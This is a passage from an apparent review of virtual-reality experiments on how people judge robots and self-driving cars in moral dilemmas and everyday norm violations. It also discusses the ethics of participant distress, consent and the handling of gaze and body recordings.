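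People may want a machine to save the greater number and still object to other ways of choosing between victims. In *Slam the Brakes*, Wilson and Theodorou (2019) of the University of Bath made participants passengers in a virtual car that had to crash into one of two human-looking characters. They led one group to believe that a person controlled the car, told a second that the car was autonomous without explaining how it decided, and had the car report to a third which of the characters' features had influenced its choice. Participants were distressed at being exposed to a system that chose victims by their social and demographic attributes.

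In a summary of the Bath research from the previous year, the attributes were occupation, body size and gender, and most participants said they would prefer a random choice. They considered the self-driving car less morally to blame than the supposed human driver. This is compatible with the 2015 finding that people blame robots more for failing to make a sacrifice, because the robot in that comparison had let more people die, while the car in Bath killed one person whichever way it turned.

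The Bath researchers suggest that their participants differed from those in earlier surveys because VR provoked a more emotional response. That is possible, but *How does the method change what we measure?* found only minor differences between headset and written versions of traffic dilemmas. Another explanation is that the Bath participants could say that they disliked the whole basis of the choice, whereas earlier respondents had to pick a victim and could not say that they would rather toss a coin.

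In everyday matters, people seem to expect robots to behave much as humans should. In *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants’ Perception* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), people played a competitive scavenger hunt with a robot. For one group, the robot broke norms in ways such as cheating and making loud noises. These participants noticed the violations, and they trusted the robot less, enjoyed themselves less and felt more uncomfortable than the control group. The researchers conclude that people expect robots to follow both descriptive and injunctive norms.

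Their summary mentions no headset or virtual scene, so the result is not evidence about VR. It also cannot show how much each kind of norm mattered, because the same group experienced both kinds of violation, and cheating alone might have caused most of the loss of trust. Still, the experiment helps correct the focus on dilemmas, since robots will have far more chances to be noisy or unfair than to choose who dies.

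Researchers could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking about the robot directly. A participant in a virtual ward could say what a nurse should do and then what a robot should do in the same situation. Recordings of nurses would be a reasonable starting point where the answers agreed, but the norm base would need a separate entry for the robot where they differed. *When I Choose for You*, by Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska, begins a related comparison. Twenty people sat beside a research assistant, read 42 dilemmas on a monitor and chose what the assistant should do. They made more rule-based choices about personal relationships than about whether to tell a comforting lie. The researchers expect more utilitarian choices when a robot takes the assistant's place, but so far have published only the human baseline.

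### Distress, consent and recordings of the body

The experiments that supply this data can treat people badly. Ramirez and LaBarge, whose criticisms Pucci and Gagliardi review, argue that if it would be wrong to let people have a certain experience in reality, it would also be wrong to give it to them in a virtual scene that they experience as real. They call this the Equivalence Principle. They also object that the footbridge dilemma encourages participants to think of another person's body as a tool.

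As with the virtual Milgram experiment, greater realism would make the ethical problem worse. Some experiments may have avoided harm because they were unconvincing. In one virtual trolley dilemma, for example, participants looked down on the tracks from midair.

Researchers can still make these scenes less distressing. Kallioinen and colleagues stopped the animation and sound just before each impact, and told participants about the content before they gave written consent. Stopping early has little effect on the results when researchers only want to know which action people prefer, but it would matter more in a study of regret.

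For a hospital robot, the principle is much less restrictive. Researchers may ask someone to wait in a real queue, visit a real ward or watch a robot enter a room without knocking, so they may also put people in virtual versions of these scenes. Most of the norms a social robot needs concern situations like these. Designers who want to study violent or terrifying situations should have to explain why their robot is likely to face them.

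Researchers often have to hide what they are measuring to observe natural manners, which makes consent harder to obtain. They can explain the purpose afterwards and let participants withdraw their recordings. They should also ask separately about using the recordings to test psychological theories and to train robots, because someone might gladly help a university study personal space but object to a company copying their behaviour into a product. They should ask before training any model, because removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult.

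An experiment's location and design can add to the risk. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which 33 people faced trolley and footbridge dilemmas on their own headsets at home. Remote experiments could include people who live far from a university, but a researcher who is not in the room may not notice that a participant is upset. Another team gave some participants avatars designed to look like them, which put more strain on them but taught the researchers little more about their choices. The avatars raised participants' physiological arousal without significantly changing how often they chose to harm someone.

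Gaze and bodily recordings need particular care because they can reveal personal traits as well as norms. In experiments described earlier, researchers linked quiet speech and averted eyes to social anxiety, the distance kept from Asian-looking agents to implicit racial preferences, and the force of a push to callousness. A participant who agreed to walk across a virtual station may not have expected to disclose any of this. An employer or insurer could misuse the recordings or misread them, since these links are tendencies across groups and a poor basis for judging one person.

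Removing names only partly protects participants, because their voice, height and gait may still identify them. It would be safer to extract what the robot needs, such as how far people stayed from a seated stranger, and then delete the raw recordings. But then nobody could check whether people kept that distance out of courtesy or only to avoid the stranger's outstretched legs. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the recordings under restricted access until other researchers have checked the norm, and to tell participants the deletion date before they put on the headset.
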